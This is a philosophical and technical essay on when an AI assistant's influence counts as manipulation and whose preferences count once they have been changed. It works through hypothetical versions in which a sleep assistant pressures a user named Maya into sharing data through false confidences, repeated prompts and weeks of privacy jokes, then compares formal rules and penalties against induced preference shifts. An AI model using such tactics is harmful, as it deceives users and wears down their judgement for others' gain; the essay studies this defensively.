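It is also unclear what has to stay hidden for influence to count as manipulation. Klenk lists the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism and the way somebody produced the message. If hiding how a message was produced were enough, any unlabelled text from an AI system would be manipulative, even a train timetable. If hiding the mechanism were enough, most health warnings would be too, because few people know how they work on the mind. The purpose is probably the most defensible answer. In version C, Maya hears the assistant confide in her and make its request, and she assumes that both are part of helping her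 sleep. She doesn't know that the assistant confides in her to make her feel she owes an answer to the request.

### Influence that leaves judgement out

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who developed the idea of nudges with the economist Richard Thaler, proposes a different test: an influence is manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage or appeal to a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. The idea is that a choice belongs to someone because she can think about it, so an influence that works only if she doesn't think fails to treat the choice as hers. The test doesn't require anything to be hidden, so it can cover Janice's father. It also allows for degrees, which suits nudges. For example, a surgeon can tell a patient that 90% of people survive an operation or that 10% die. The facts are the same, but more patients seem to agree to the operation when they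 hear the first version.

The word "sufficiently" makes Sunstein's test hard to apply. A passenger who yells to warn a driver about an accident gives him no time to reflect, but does nothing wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) adds the examples of showing a smoker graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body, which may tell him nothing new, and asking someone to imagine being on the receiving end of their own behaviour. These influences work more on feeling than on deliberation, but they needn't be manipulative. If we say that they engage deliberation enough, given how serious the danger is, we have decided that they are proper before applying the test. Klenk similarly complains that the test depends on an unstated theory of which influences are appropriate.

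On a stricter reading, manipulation would include only influences that bypass thought altogether, as people imagine hypnosis and subliminal advertising do. That would exclude the warnings, but also nagging, flattery and guilt trips, whose targets are thinking the whole time.

Sunstein doubts that any precise definition can capture the everyday concept of manipulation. In a 2025 book he proposes a legal right against certain kinds of manipulation, and he thinks an approximate definition is enough for that purpose. His test serves it fairly well, because even without a theory that covers every case, a regulator can often tell whether a design gives people a chance to think.

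### Trickery

In 1996, the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed that manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. Beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and emotions should fit the situation. Noggle, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's survey of the topic (revised March 2026), illustrates this kind of account with Shakespeare's Iago. Iago gives Othello false beliefs, unwarranted suspicions and irrational emotions. A liar does only the first, but all three seem to be the same kind of trick.

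Noggle's account can explain why some emotional appeals are acceptable. Fear is a fitting response to lung cancer, so a frightening picture on a cigarette packet doesn't trick anyone. Klenk imagines a digital health assistant that looks through a user's purchases and says, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal". On Noggle's account, whether this is manipulation depends on whether shame is a fitting response to a meal, and usually it isn't.

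It also explains how someone can manipulate with the truth. Carroll, Chan and colleagues give the example of a person who doesn't want you to board a plane and tells you about recent crashes. The crashes all happened, but you now pay them far more attention than they deserve, and probably have a false belief about how risky your own flight is. Version B works the same way, because the benefits the assistant mentions may all be real.

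Philosophers disagree about who sets the ideals. On Noggle's original version, a manipulator tries to induce a state that he regards as faulty. Janice's father thinks she ought to feel guilty, so on this version he isn't manipulating her. An assistant may not regard any state as faulty or fitting, and then the test can't be applied. Other philosophers use an objective standard, which avoids both problems but requires somebody to say how much a person ought to care about privacy. If Maya was more guarded than her situation warranted, Version E would have moved her closer to the ideal and wouldn't count as manipulation, even though the assistant used exactly the same method on her.

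Pressure is harder still to classify, because a person can give in to nagging or a charm offensive without acquiring any false belief or unfitting emotion. In their 1986 history of informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who isn't convinced that he needs a drug but takes it because his doctor will be upset if he refuses. They count this as manipulation even if the doctor hasn't misled him.

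Noggle's more recent "Mistake Account" (2025) is meant to cover such cases. He argues that someone who gives in to pressure also makes a mistake, because she acts against her own better judgement. That may describe Maya at the fifth prompt in version D. But if the prompts irritate her enough, tapping "allow" could be a sensible way to get some peace, and then she has made no mistake. The designer who made peace so hard to get would still seem to have manipulated her.

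### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's own account concerns why the influencer chose a particular method. He proposes that someone manipulates another person when they try to get her to do, think or feel something and disregard whether their method reveals any reasons she may have for doing so. Klenk first called this careless influence. He now calls it indifference because, as *Rethinking Manipulation* explains, "careless" wrongly suggested laziness, when manipulators often plan very carefully.

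Klenk's best argument is that manipulators don't need their victims to be ignorant or mistaken. They want a result, and will use truth, lies or guilt, depending on what works. This explains how a person can manipulate openly, as Zaire's advertisers do. Klenk believes it also covers Janice's father, but that is less certain, because the father may think his fear really is a reason for her to stay at home.

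To apply the test, we ask what the influencer would have done if the method had revealed no reasons. Klenk takes the reminders that the meditation app Headspace sends its users. If the designers would have sent them even if they gave users no reason to meditate, simply because reminders increase use, the reminders are manipulative. (His manuscript attaches that verdict to the opposite answer, but his definition requires this one.)

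Critics can object that the account covers too much. Klenk accepts that it counts a great deal of ordinary selling as manipulative, and replies that manipulation isn't wrong by definition. Parents, for example, often get small children to do things without revealing the reasons, and he suspects this is often permissible. The job candidate may still be a problem for the account, because she chose her suit for the impression it makes, whether or not it reveals a reason to hire her, and so appears to count as a manipulator. If she does, the account needs a separate theory of when manipulation wrongs somebody.

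The definition may also cover too little, because it mentions only reasons in favour of what the influencer wants. An enthusiast for data sharing might tell Maya about every real benefit because these are reasons to share, but never think to mention the risks. He isn't indifferent to whether he reveals her reasons for sharing, so the definition doesn't count this as manipulation. Maya could still complain that he left out the risks.

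### Four features to look for in a model

All four accounts were developed mainly to describe influence by people or by technology in general. Carroll, Chan and colleagues instead worked out what researchers could look for in a particular AI system. They identify four features that existing definitions draw on and discuss how to measure each one, without offering another definition.

**Incentive.** Researchers can draw a diagram of causes and effects, with points for the system's decisions, the relevant facts about the world (including the user's state of mind), and the system's score. The system has an incentive to change Maya's attitude to privacy if a path runs from its decisions, through her attitude, to its score. In version E, such a path could run from the jokes, through her growing openness, to her ratings. The results depend on how the researchers define the points, such as whether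 they treat Maya's trust and her preferences as one point or two. Carroll, Chan and colleagues knew of no work that had applied such diagrams to language models when they published their analysis in 2023.

**Intent.** They use "intent" without implying consciousness. A system intends an effect if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will serve some objective. One test is to change the consequences of its actions and see whether it adapts. Researchers could run Maya's assistant with simulated users, some of whom relax when it jokes about privacy and others only when it flatters them. If it learns to joke with the first group and flatter the second, it is probably using both as means to the same end. If it jokes with everyone, the jokes may be a habit. Other proposals require knowing what the system expects to happen and which outcomes it favours. A language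 model doesn't display these, so researchers would have to find them with interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings.

**Covertness** is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Asking users about this can be unreliable. They may say yes when asked whether an assistant tried to influence them, because people tend to agree with whatever a question suggests. They can also be wrong about how the assistant works, as its own designers sometimes are. An indirect measure is whether users can predict the assistant's behaviour. If a user could foresee that mentioning something personal would get her a warm reply, less of the assistant's influence would be hidden from her.

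**Harm.** On one definition that Carroll, Chan and colleagues discuss, an action harms someone if she would have been better off on balance without it. A trial with a comparison group could estimate how she would have fared without it, but somebody would still have to judge which outcome was better for her. Manipulation doesn't require harm, since people sometimes manipulate others for their own good. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a friend uses a manipulative tactic to stop a woman going back to an abusive partner. She may be much better off, but it would still have been preferable to help her in some other way.

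None of the four features (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) is enough by itself to make influence manipulative. A program that chooses the order of maths exercises has an incentive to change what pupils believe about maths, and it would be useless if it didn't. A barely trained system could say something manipulative by chance, without intent. Carroll, Chan and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation, but the open guilt trip gives us reason to doubt that. We can measure the four features without settling this question. An assistant that scores high on incentive, intent and harm deserves attention even if its users know exactly what it is doing.

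### Whether manipulation needs an intention

If version E arose from training, perhaps nobody intended it, and on some accounts it would then not be manipulation. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum require an intention to influence, and so does Noggle. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) describes Noggle's manipulator as someone who intentionally influences another person's attitudes.

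In the philosopher Marcia Baron's view, a manipulator needn't be aware of any intention to manipulate. It is enough that she is pursuing some aim and is reckless about how she achieves it. This fits a company that trains an assistant on users' ratings and never checks how the assistant gets them. The company made no effort to rule out the change in Maya's attitude.

Sunstein's test, as he words it, does not require intention, because it describes only how the influence relates to the person's judgement. An objective version of the trickery account need not require intention either, if we drop the idea of an attempt and look only at the faulty state that results. Klenk's definition requires an aim, though not a conscious one. The blog post *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* sorts influences within a wider class, those that are not accidental.

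That class is the right one for assistants. A very tall man may intimidate people without meaning to, but that is an accident of his height. If an assistant once happened to joke about people who tape over their webcams, any effect on Maya would also be an accident. But if training preserved the jokes because they raised ratings, their effect on users explains why the assistant still makes them, so it isn't a coincidence that Maya relaxes, even though nobody planned it. A definition that requires intention misses little between people, because influence that nobody intends is usually accidental, but training can give an assistant influence that is neither intended nor accidental.

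Intention still matters for blame. An operator who instructs an assistant to wear down users' concern for privacy does something worse than a developer who fails to notice that training has this effect. Carroll, Chan and colleagues stress that describing a system as having intent doesn't relieve its designers of responsibility.

### The accounts applied to Maya

The table assumes that the assistant or someone behind it meets each account's requirement about intention, so that the other differences are easier to see.

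| Version | Hidden influence | Leaves judgement out | Trickery | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: explains benefits and risks, asks once | No | No | No | No, if it gives the explanation because it bears on her choice |
| B: mentions only the benefits | Yes, if hiding the risks counts | Partly | Yes | Only if it chose the benefits for their effect |
| C: offers confidences so that she feels indebted | Yes, unless she recognises the tactic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
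| D: sets a default and asks until she gives in | No | Yes | On the 1996 account, no; on the 2025 account, yes if she acts against her better judgement | Yes |
| E: makes her care less over several weeks | Yes | Yes | Only if her new attitude is faulty | Yes |

The accounts come closest to agreeing on Version C. The assistant doesn't sleep, so its remark about finding it hard to switch off is false, and Maya owes it nothing in return. But the hidden-influence account depends on Maya not recognising the tactic, and that may not matter. In Youngme Moon's experiments, people returned a computer's confidences even though they knew it was a computer. If Maya recognised the tactic and still felt obliged to answer, it would have worked in much the same way without being hidden.

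All the prompts in version D are in plain view, but a defender of the hidden-influence account can say that D wrongs Maya in some other way, perhaps by harassing her. The disagreement still has practical consequences. Klenk compares definitions of manipulation to searchlights, because each one draws designers' attention to some things and away from others. A team worried about hidden influence might add a notice that the assistant will ask again, which would not help Maya, while a team worried about pressure would limit the number of prompts.

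On Klenk's indifference account, whether B is manipulative depends on why the assistant mentioned the benefits. The same words could be manipulative from one assistant and acceptable from another, even though both would misinform Maya equally. The trickery account handles B better, since Maya ends up with a false idea of the risk in either case. But it is harder to apply to E, because we would first have to know how much Maya ought to care about privacy, which the indifference account doesn't require. Developers who want to avoid manipulation could therefore use both tests, asking whether the assistant would still have sent the message if it gave the user no reason, and whether the user would decide differently if she knew what the assistant had left out.

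Some philosophers think the search for a single definition is a mistake. Shlomo Cohen (2025) argues that cases are more or less manipulative depending on how closely they resemble clear examples, in features such as exploiting weaknesses, lacking transparency and having unwanted effects. Barnhill suggests that in applied ethics, identifying the feature that troubles us and asking whether it is objectionable often matters more than agreeing on a definition. That advice works well for Maya, because we can object to B for withholding the risks, or to D for wearing her down, without first deciding whether the two have anything in common.

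### Is all influence the same?

A sceptic might say that there was never a neutral way to ask Maya, because every request has some wording and every setting has some default, and these all push her one way or another. On this view, people who complain about E are only complaining that the influence succeeded.

Influencing other people's choices is sometimes unavoidable, but that doesn't justify every way of doing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with a crowded subway train. A man on his way to a job interview can't avoid bumping into other passengers. That doesn't permit him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Similarly, a company has to decide whether data sharing starts on or off, but it isn't entitled to switch it on because tired users won't turn it off.

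A more careful sceptic would say that influences differ only by degree, and there is certainly a large grey area. *The Rise of Digital Manipulation*, a blog post, describes a mental health assistant that influences its users by appealing to social stereotypes. This is neither persuasion nor coercion, but that alone doesn't make it manipulation. Cohen even denies that manipulation is typically bad, because people often use non-rational influence kindly, for example to put an insecure person at ease.

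Even if much of this is right, A and E still differ. Suppose that Maya's calendar is empty. An assistant that honestly explains what her calendar would add has almost nothing to say, and she has little reason to share it. The jokes about webcam tape in E would work just as well. Legitimate persuasion tends to lose its force when the reasons disappear, and the influence in E doesn't. Developers could test for this by varying how useful a user's data would be and checking whether the assistant asks for it less often, and succeeds less often, when it is less useful. The results might form a continuum, but A and E would be far apart on it.

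### What is special about an assistant

Klenk (2025), in *Ethics of Generative AI*, begins with a woman in a café talking to an old friend, which is an AI system. It listens patiently, never interrupts, and reassured her when she lost her job. It once became oddly forgetful and shallow, but that has been fixed. The scene shows most of what distinguishes an assistant's influence from that of a poster or a salesman.

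Maya's assistant has information about her in particular, which might include that she worries about her job and sleeps worst before meetings with her manager. Zaire's advertisers could only guess about women approaching thirty. The assistant also adapts to her over time. A poster shows everyone the same message, and a salesman can change his approach when a customer frowns but usually sees her only once. An assistant can use in March what it learned from a refusal in January.

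Their conversations are private as well. When a political party broadcasts an advertisement, its opponents can watch it and reply. Nobody else reads what the assistant says to Maya, so no friend can point out that it has been joking about privacy a lot lately. Even the company may not know what it says. Carroll, Chan and colleagues cite Willis, who writes on consumer law and warns that firms that tailor messages to individuals may produce too many versions to monitor, or to recover afterwards.

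Finally, Maya trusts the assistant as a helper. She discounts what a salesman says because she expects him to want something, but she thinks the assistant is interested in her sleep, so she hears its question about her calendar much as she would hear a doctor's. Many participants trusted the adaptive chatbot's questions in the same way.

A close human friend may also know Maya well, adapt to her, talk to her in private and have her trust. But he would risk losing her friendship if she found out that he had been secretly trying to influence her, and he can't do the same to a million other people. Nor was his manner trained on strangers' ratings. An assistant can combine a friend's access with a company's objectives, which gives some support to Tarsney's argument in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards than we ordinarily apply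 to people. Small things that we overlook in one another may then be unacceptable in an assistant. If a friend tells Maya that he finds it hard to switch off at night too, he is usually being sympathetic, and it is probably true. If an assistant tells her the same thing, it is false, and it may be there only because it gets people to talk.

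## Whose preferences count once the assistant has changed them

At the end of version E, Maya is content. If a friend told her that she had become careless with her data, she would answer that she had stopped fussing. The Maya of a few weeks earlier would have been dismayed. An assistant can't satisfy both, and we can't decide which one it should serve from a theory of manipulation alone. We can use such a theory to condemn the jokes and the warm replies, but we would still need to decide whether the preference they produced is now Maya's own and deserves the respect we normally give to what people want.

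### What makes a preference one's own

In a 1971 article, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt compared two drug addicts, one who wishes his craving had no hold on him and one who is happy to have the same craving. Frankfurt argued that when the first takes the drug, he acts on a desire he doesn't want to act on, so he isn't acting of his own free will. The second has made the desire his own by endorsing it. On this view, a desire is someone's own if it fits her preferences about which desires to act on, a kind of meta-preference.

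The test works well for version D, where Maya gives in at the fifth prompt but would rather be someone who didn't. In version E she wants to share and likes being relaxed about it, so the new preference passes the test. Critics have long objected that a process that changes someone's desires can also change which desires she endorses, and weeks of conversation with an assistant could do both.

John Christman, another philosopher of autonomy, proposed in 1991 judging a desire by how it developed. A desire is someone's own if she didn't resist its development when she paid attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention. Her reflection must also be reasonably rational, and her ability to reflect must be unimpaired. If somebody had shown Maya, in the second week of version E, a list of every joke and warm reply that had made her more open, she would probably have objected,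 so the preference fails the test. The same list wouldn't trouble her in version F, because she had asked for help in worrying less. Unlike limits on the size and speed of change, Christman's test can therefore distinguish E from F.

But it matters when Maya sees the list. After six weeks she might laugh at it. By then the assistant may have worn away the concern that would have made her object. Christman's condition about impaired reflection should cover that, but to apply it we would have to know whether she is laughing out of sound judgement or because of six weeks of jokes. The test also rejects some preferences that seem authentic. For example, a child who fought every piano lesson can grow into an adult whose love of music is plainly her own.

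Nora Ammann applies similar ideas to AI in *The Value Change Problem*, a sequence of essays. She compares people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening and going to concerts until he hears what a friend hears in it. Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. We can see something wrong in Elsa's case without deciding whether loving jazz is good. Ammann suggests that the difference is self-determination, meaning how far the person directs the process and whether she can slow, stop or redirect it.

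A third listener, Finley, starts with no opinion of jazz and becomes obsessed with it after weeks of jazz videos from a recommender system. Ammann finds this case mixed. Finley had no prior wish to learn about jazz, and the platform may have encouraged compulsive viewing, but nobody coerced Finley as the cult coerced Elsa. Version E is closer to Finley's case than to Elsa's, except that Finley could see that the videos were about jazz. Maya thought she was talking about sleep, so she had no chance to stop or redirect a change in her attitude to privacy.

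Ammann presents self-determination as a starting point and expects education and parenting to test it. Small children direct very little of their own upbringing. Adults also choose changes they can't reverse halfway, such as becoming a parent. A person can also lose any wish to stop a change while still being able to stop it. In version F, Maya can tell the assistant to stop whenever she likes, but if the help works, she will be less and less inclined to.

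### Why later satisfaction proves little

Asking Maya how she feels afterwards is an unreliable way to settle the matter, as Jon Elster's book *Sour Grapes* (1983) explains. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster called preferences "adaptive" when they adjust in this way to what a person can get, without her intending it. He distinguished them from preferences that a person changes deliberately, as when she trains herself to want less.

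Version D could produce an adaptive preference even if the assistant never argued for sharing. After a month, a company holds Maya's location records and she can't get them back. Caring about them would only upset her, so she comes to think they never mattered. Her satisfaction is real, but it comes from adjusting to a loss, so the company would be wrong to treat it as approval.

Elster suggested that adaptive preferences tend to reverse when the options change back, while lessons from experience usually last. The company could delete everything and let Maya choose again. If she became guarded, her earlier indifference was probably an adaptation. If she stayed relaxed, we could rule out adaptation but not version E, where the change lasts because the assistant altered what she cares about.

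Users' satisfaction is evidence of a good change only if good changes produce it more often than bad ones do. Suppose 90% of users who change their minds for good reasons say they are happy with the result, and so do 90% of those whose objections an assistant has gradually worn away. Then knowing that a user says they are happy doesn't help us work out which group they belong to.

Adapting our preferences to our circumstances is not always a mistake. A runner who injures her knee may take up swimming and come to prefer it, and it would be odd to tell her that the preference isn't really hers. But if someone had injured her knee to sell her a pool membership, we could still reject her satisfaction as a defence.

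### Changing people and keeping them the same

Ammann argues that it would also be a mistake for an assistant to preserve people as it finds them, though this would be its best policy if we distrusted every changed preference. In her workshop summary, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, she asks that AI systems neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. A society that stopped its members from taking up new pursuits would deny them a kind of freedom, and an assistant could do the same on a smaller scale.

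She calls one way this can happen "value collapse", drawing on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. When people measure a value explicitly, they start to notice what the measure covers and overlook the rest. Students and teachers who concentrate on grades may stop noticing curiosity, which grades capture badly, and so also stop noticing that grades leave something out. An assistant that recommends hobbies by matching a list of recorded tastes could keep its user from discovering a taste that isn't on the list. A permanent note that Maya "prefers privacy" would protect her from pressure, but it could also prevent the assistant from telling her about a safer way to share her calendar.

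*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the worry from individuals to whole populations. It argues that systems strongly aligned to people's past preferences will fit those people less and less as society changes. If millions of people took advice from such systems, the advice could also slow that change.

One view that would remove the difficulty is that a person's fundamental values should never change, and nobody should want them to. Only her views about how to serve them should change. Perhaps Maya keeps her messages private because she values loyalty to her friends. Her privacy settings are then a means to loyalty. On this view, an assistant needs only to find out what her fundamental values are and serve them.

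The reply fits many cases, because people who seem to have changed their preferences have often just learned more about how to get what they already wanted. But people seldom have a fixed set of values from which all their other preferences follow, as the reply's defenders may concede. Parents, for example, often find that they care about their child in a way that none of their earlier values explains. Even in Maya's case, the assistant would have to find out whether she now thinks sharing is compatible with loyalty or cares less about being loyal. The second possibility was our original worry, and that change could still happen even if she ought not to want it.

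### Eight ways to choose a judge

Carroll and colleagues model the same problem by giving each state of mind its own reward function. Developers then have to decide which function to use to score each day, and the paper compares eight formulas for making that choice.

- **Present self.** The person she is on each day scores that day.
- **Final self.** The person she has become by the end scores the whole period.
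- **Initial self.** The person she was at the start scores the whole period.
- **Natural self.** The person she would have been on each day, had the assistant done nothing, scores that day.
- **Privileged self.** Developers pick one state of mind, such as Maya when she is calm and well informed, to score everything.
- **Constrained influence.** The present self does the scoring, but the assistant may use only policies under which her state of mind develops just as it would have done anyway.
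- **Ignoring the future.** The assistant maximises the present self's score for the current day alone.
- **Every self gains.** Each state of mind she could reach must rate the policy at least as highly as doing nothing. If several policies pass, the assistant must choose one that can't be improved for one self without making it worse for another.

We can try all eight on the numerical version of Maya, who starts guarded. A day of plain service is worth 2 to both her guarded self and her relaxed self. A day of pressing is worth −4 to her guarded self and 0 to her relaxed self, and a day of data-based service is worth −1 to her guarded self and 5 to her relaxed self.

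| Rule | What the assistant does over 30 days | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Present self | Presses on day one | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final self | Presses on day one | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial self | Gives plain service | Can lock in old preferences, or pursue them at her later expense |
| Natural self | Gives plain service | Gives up on improving her preferences beyond what would have happened anyway |
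| Privileged self | Gives plain service if developers favour guarded Maya, presses if they favour relaxed Maya | Somebody has to know which self is right |
| Constrained influence | Gives plain service | Forbids good influence along with bad |
| Ignoring the future | Gives plain service | Permits clickbait and makes long-term help harder |
| Every self gains | Depends on what "doing nothing" means | Often permits nothing else |

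The present self and the final self both favour pressing because they count approval that pressing created. The final self favours it from two days on, and the present self from four. Over thirty days, the final self scores pressing first at 145 and plain service at 60. She also gives no weight to the distress of the first day, because she no longer shares it.

People often understand an experience better in retrospect, which is a reason to ask the user for her view after the assistant has changed her preferences. But if the assistant has spent a month shaping her opinions, she is a poor judge of it, because she will be relying on the opinions it shaped.

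### Serving the person she was

Maya's initial self seems a safer judge, since nothing the assistant does can change what she valued at the start. Carroll and colleagues connect this rule with a plausible way of training, in which developers learn what users want at the outset and then train the assistant over long simulated conversations to achieve it. Maya is guarded at the start and much prefers plain service to being pressed, so the assistant doesn't press her.

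Now suppose that Maya started the month relaxed but became guarded after ten days, when a friend's account was hacked, and that pressing could make her relaxed again. Twenty days remain. By the preferences she had at the start of the month, a day of pressing scores 0 and each of the following nineteen days scores 5, for a total of 95, compared with 40 for plain service. The assistant therefore presses her until she stops worrying. By the guarded preferences she has when the pressing starts, this plan scores −23. Carroll and colleagues call such cases "reward lock-in". Asking her again every month might not help, because a user whom the assistant has kept relaxed will say that she wants to stay that way.

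They also describe a cooking game in which a player comes to enjoy whichever job she does. At first she cares only about carrying plates. A robot that serves her initial preferences has a reason to stop her from picking up an onion, because she might come to like it, even when delivering the onion would help the team. A robot that serves her current preferences, whatever they become, has a reason to steer her towards onions. The game needs three onions for every plate, so a player who enjoys onions can score more points, and the robot gains by blocking the plates until she changes jobs. Either way, the robot interferes with a preference she would otherwise have formed by playing.

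Serving a user's initial self can even require changing the user. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man named Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his assistant could motivate him to. If he did become a poet, he would come to hate the life. The best policy according to his current ambition is to push him into poetry and keep pushing, even though every step is worth −10 according to the values he would have as a poet.

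Someone could defend the pushing, since Derek knew that poetry might make him miserable and wanted it anyway. Frankfurt's test would support that defence if he were unhappy but still proud to be a poet. But in the example his values have changed as well as his mood, and the assistant keeps him working for an ambition he no longer has. The same thing can happen on a smaller scale. Another user drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but always falls one unit short of his target. The assistant can frighten him into aiming for three, and then he drinks two. His original self rates the result at 0, up from −1, but it rates −5 by the values he now holds, because he is anxious and still missing his target.

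Judging by the natural self avoids some of the lock-in. Suppose Maya would have relaxed without the assistant on the sixteenth day, because her friends had all started sharing. Judging by her initial self would keep her on plain service for the whole month. Judging by her natural self would give her fifteen days of plain service and fifteen of data-based service, for a total of 105, with no reason to press her. But without the assistant, Derek would never become a poet or learn to hate it. His natural self is therefore still ambitious, and this rule pushes him into poetry too. The rule also requires guessing who someone would have become, and that person may not be wise. Left alone, Maya might have relaxed because of a misleading advertisement.

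Counting the present self's preferences gave the wrong answer for Maya, but here it leads the assistant to leave Derek alone, because he would be unhappy as a poet and give low scores. When the final self's preferences count instead, Carroll and colleagues find that the assistant keeps Derek writing until the last step and then stops. His ambition apparently returns in time for him to look back on his career with approval.

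### When every self has to gain

Carroll and colleagues marked how acceptable the best policies were in five of their examples: Bob and the conspiracy theories, Derek, clickbait, Diana the tired exerciser and the man who drinks too little water. They warn that the marks are their own moral judgements. Only constrained influence and the rule that every self must gain avoided an outright bad mark in all five. Constrained influence avoided one because its best policy was to do nothing in every example, if we count ordinary news as doing nothing. The other rule avoided one largely because its best policy was to do nothing in four of them.

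The constraint on influence is especially broad because a state of mind includes beliefs. In version A, the assistant honestly explains what Maya's calendar would add. If the explanation changes her mind, she has developed differently than she would have without it. The rule therefore forbids the explanation, and it would also forbid a tutor from teaching.

The last rule is more promising because it can permit influence. Carroll and colleagues imagine Taylor, who can't choose between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. After taking up either career, Taylor would prefer it to the other, and would still agree with the undecided Taylor that staying stuck is worst. The rule therefore lets an assistant encourage either career. It generalises a test the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed for nudges, which requires the person to judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it.

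Whether the rule protects Maya depends on what counts as doing nothing. Suppose it means having no assistant, which both Mayas value at 0 a day. Over five days, the assistant could give plain service for three, press her on the fourth and give data-based service on the fifth. Guarded Maya scores this plan at 6 − 4 − 1 = 1 and relaxed Maya scores it at 6 + 0 + 5 = 11, so both gain compared with having no assistant. Five days of plain service wouldn't be better for both, because relaxed Maya scores that at only 10. If the plan is shortened to four days by dropping a day of plain service, guarded Maya's total falls to −1 and the rule forbids it.

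Over thirty days, the assistant could give Maya eleven days of plain service, press her on the twelfth and use her data for the remaining eighteen. Guarded Maya's total is then 22 − 4 − 18 = 0, the same as she would have had without an assistant. The plain days could also come after the pressing, because their timing doesn't affect the totals. If the assistant instead decided at random whether to press her, the average scores could satisfy the rule over even shorter periods.

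If the baseline is plain service instead, guarded Maya must end up with at least 2 for every day. Any plan that includes pressing leaves her with less, so the rule forbids it. With the weaker baseline, the rule permits both pressing and plain service, so there is no influence incentive in the technical sense. That does little to protect Maya, because a company with its own reasons for wanting her data could still press her and claim that every version of her had gained.

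If we compare an assistant with having no assistant, its useful work can offset its abuses. The more it helps Maya in the first eleven days, the more it can act against her wishes afterwards and still compare favourably. A developer that can provide plain service should therefore use it as the baseline for judging other policies, because guarded Maya could have had it all along.

### Taking away the reason to influence

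Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to ensure that a system gains nothing by changing people's preferences. This approach doesn't require deciding which preferences Maya ought to have. They call part of a system's environment "delicate" if, like a person's preferences or political beliefs, it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by acting on it deliberately. Developers may be unable to say which preferences or beliefs are best, and it may be wrong of them to rank them at all.

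Pressing affects the assistant's score by two routes. It makes Maya unhappy that day, and it changes her attitude, which raises later scores. A path-specific objective counts only the first route. Developers score each action as if her attitude had developed as it would under a default action, such as plain service. Pressing then scores −4 that day, and Maya scores the other 29 days with her guarded attitude. The thirty-day total is at most −4 + 58 = 54, compared with 60 for plain service, so the assistant has no reason to press. The method only stops the assistant from earning credit by changing her attitude, whereas a constraint on influence would require it to keep her attitude fixed.

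An assistant with no incentive to change people's preferences may still change them as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues compare a suitable delicate state to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives clumsy handling. If people's preferences are like that, removing the incentive to change them is enough to keep them safe. Version E suggests that they may not be. Suppose warm replies earn higher ratings the same evening, whatever Maya thinks about privacy. A path-specific objective still rewards those replies, and weeks of warmth could also make her careless with her data, even though the assistant gains nothing from her carelessness. Carroll and colleagues argue that many real settings lack the stability the method needs, and cite the simulated recommender system in Farquhar and colleagues' paper as an example.

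The calculation is also hard to check. It requires the score Maya would have given if the assistant had pressed her but her attitude had stayed as it was under plain service. No trial can produce that combination, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments can't identify these effects beyond a single step. Developers have to rely on a causal model of their users, which may be wrong.

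Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a penalty that can also cover side effects. They train a model on records of what users saw and chose, then use it to predict, before a new recommender system is deployed, how users' preferences would develop under it. They compare this prediction with "safe shifts", changes that they have some reason to trust. One candidate is no change at all, which they call very crude. Another is how preferences would develop under random recommendations.

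Their measure of distance is how much more the user values everything she chose under the new system than she would have after a safe shift. For Maya, suppose the safe shift is staying guarded. On the day of pressing she is still guarded, so the difference is zero. On each of the next 29 days, relaxed Maya values data-based service at 5 and guarded Maya values it at −1, a difference of 6, so the distance is 174. Pressing first scores 141 by the present self's values. If developers subtract half the distance, the score falls to 54 and plain service wins with 60. With that weight or a larger one, pressing never beats plain service, however long the period. If they subtract the whole distance, the score is −33, the same as by guarded Maya's values, so the full penalty is equivalent to using the natural self's preferences.

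Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. By their measure, a recommender system that planned for long-term engagement did 35% worse than one that looked only one step ahead, and the one-step system did 40% worse than a system trained with the penalty. Even the one-step system therefore shifted its users' preferences, which a method that only removes incentives might have missed. The simulation used one theory of how preferences change, so the percentages don't carry over to real people. The researchers said at the time that nobody had measured how much harmful influence of this kind occurs in practice.

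They also admit that the penalty will catch some harmless changes, because no list of safe shifts is complete. The penalty would discourage version F as much as version E unless somebody added the change Maya requested to the list. Random recommendations have no clear equivalent for a chat assistant, so there the method may work better for flagging conversations to review than for calculating a penalty. Developers could predict which users a new version would make much readier to share data, and review those users' conversations before releasing it.

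### Helping without a theory of the best

More recent work has refined the problem but not settled it. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that when people's moral judgements change from one occasion to the next, developers must understand why before deciding whether to follow the change. They can give the later answer more weight in training if it reflects fuller deliberation, or use methods that tolerate inconsistent data if the answers merely fluctuate. By that standard, Maya's "allow" after an honest explanation should count for more than her "allow" at the fifth prompt, although the two taps look identical in a log. *Constructive Alignment* makes the related argument that judging a system only by how well it satisfies expressed preferences can't distinguish respecting users from successfully shaping what they want.

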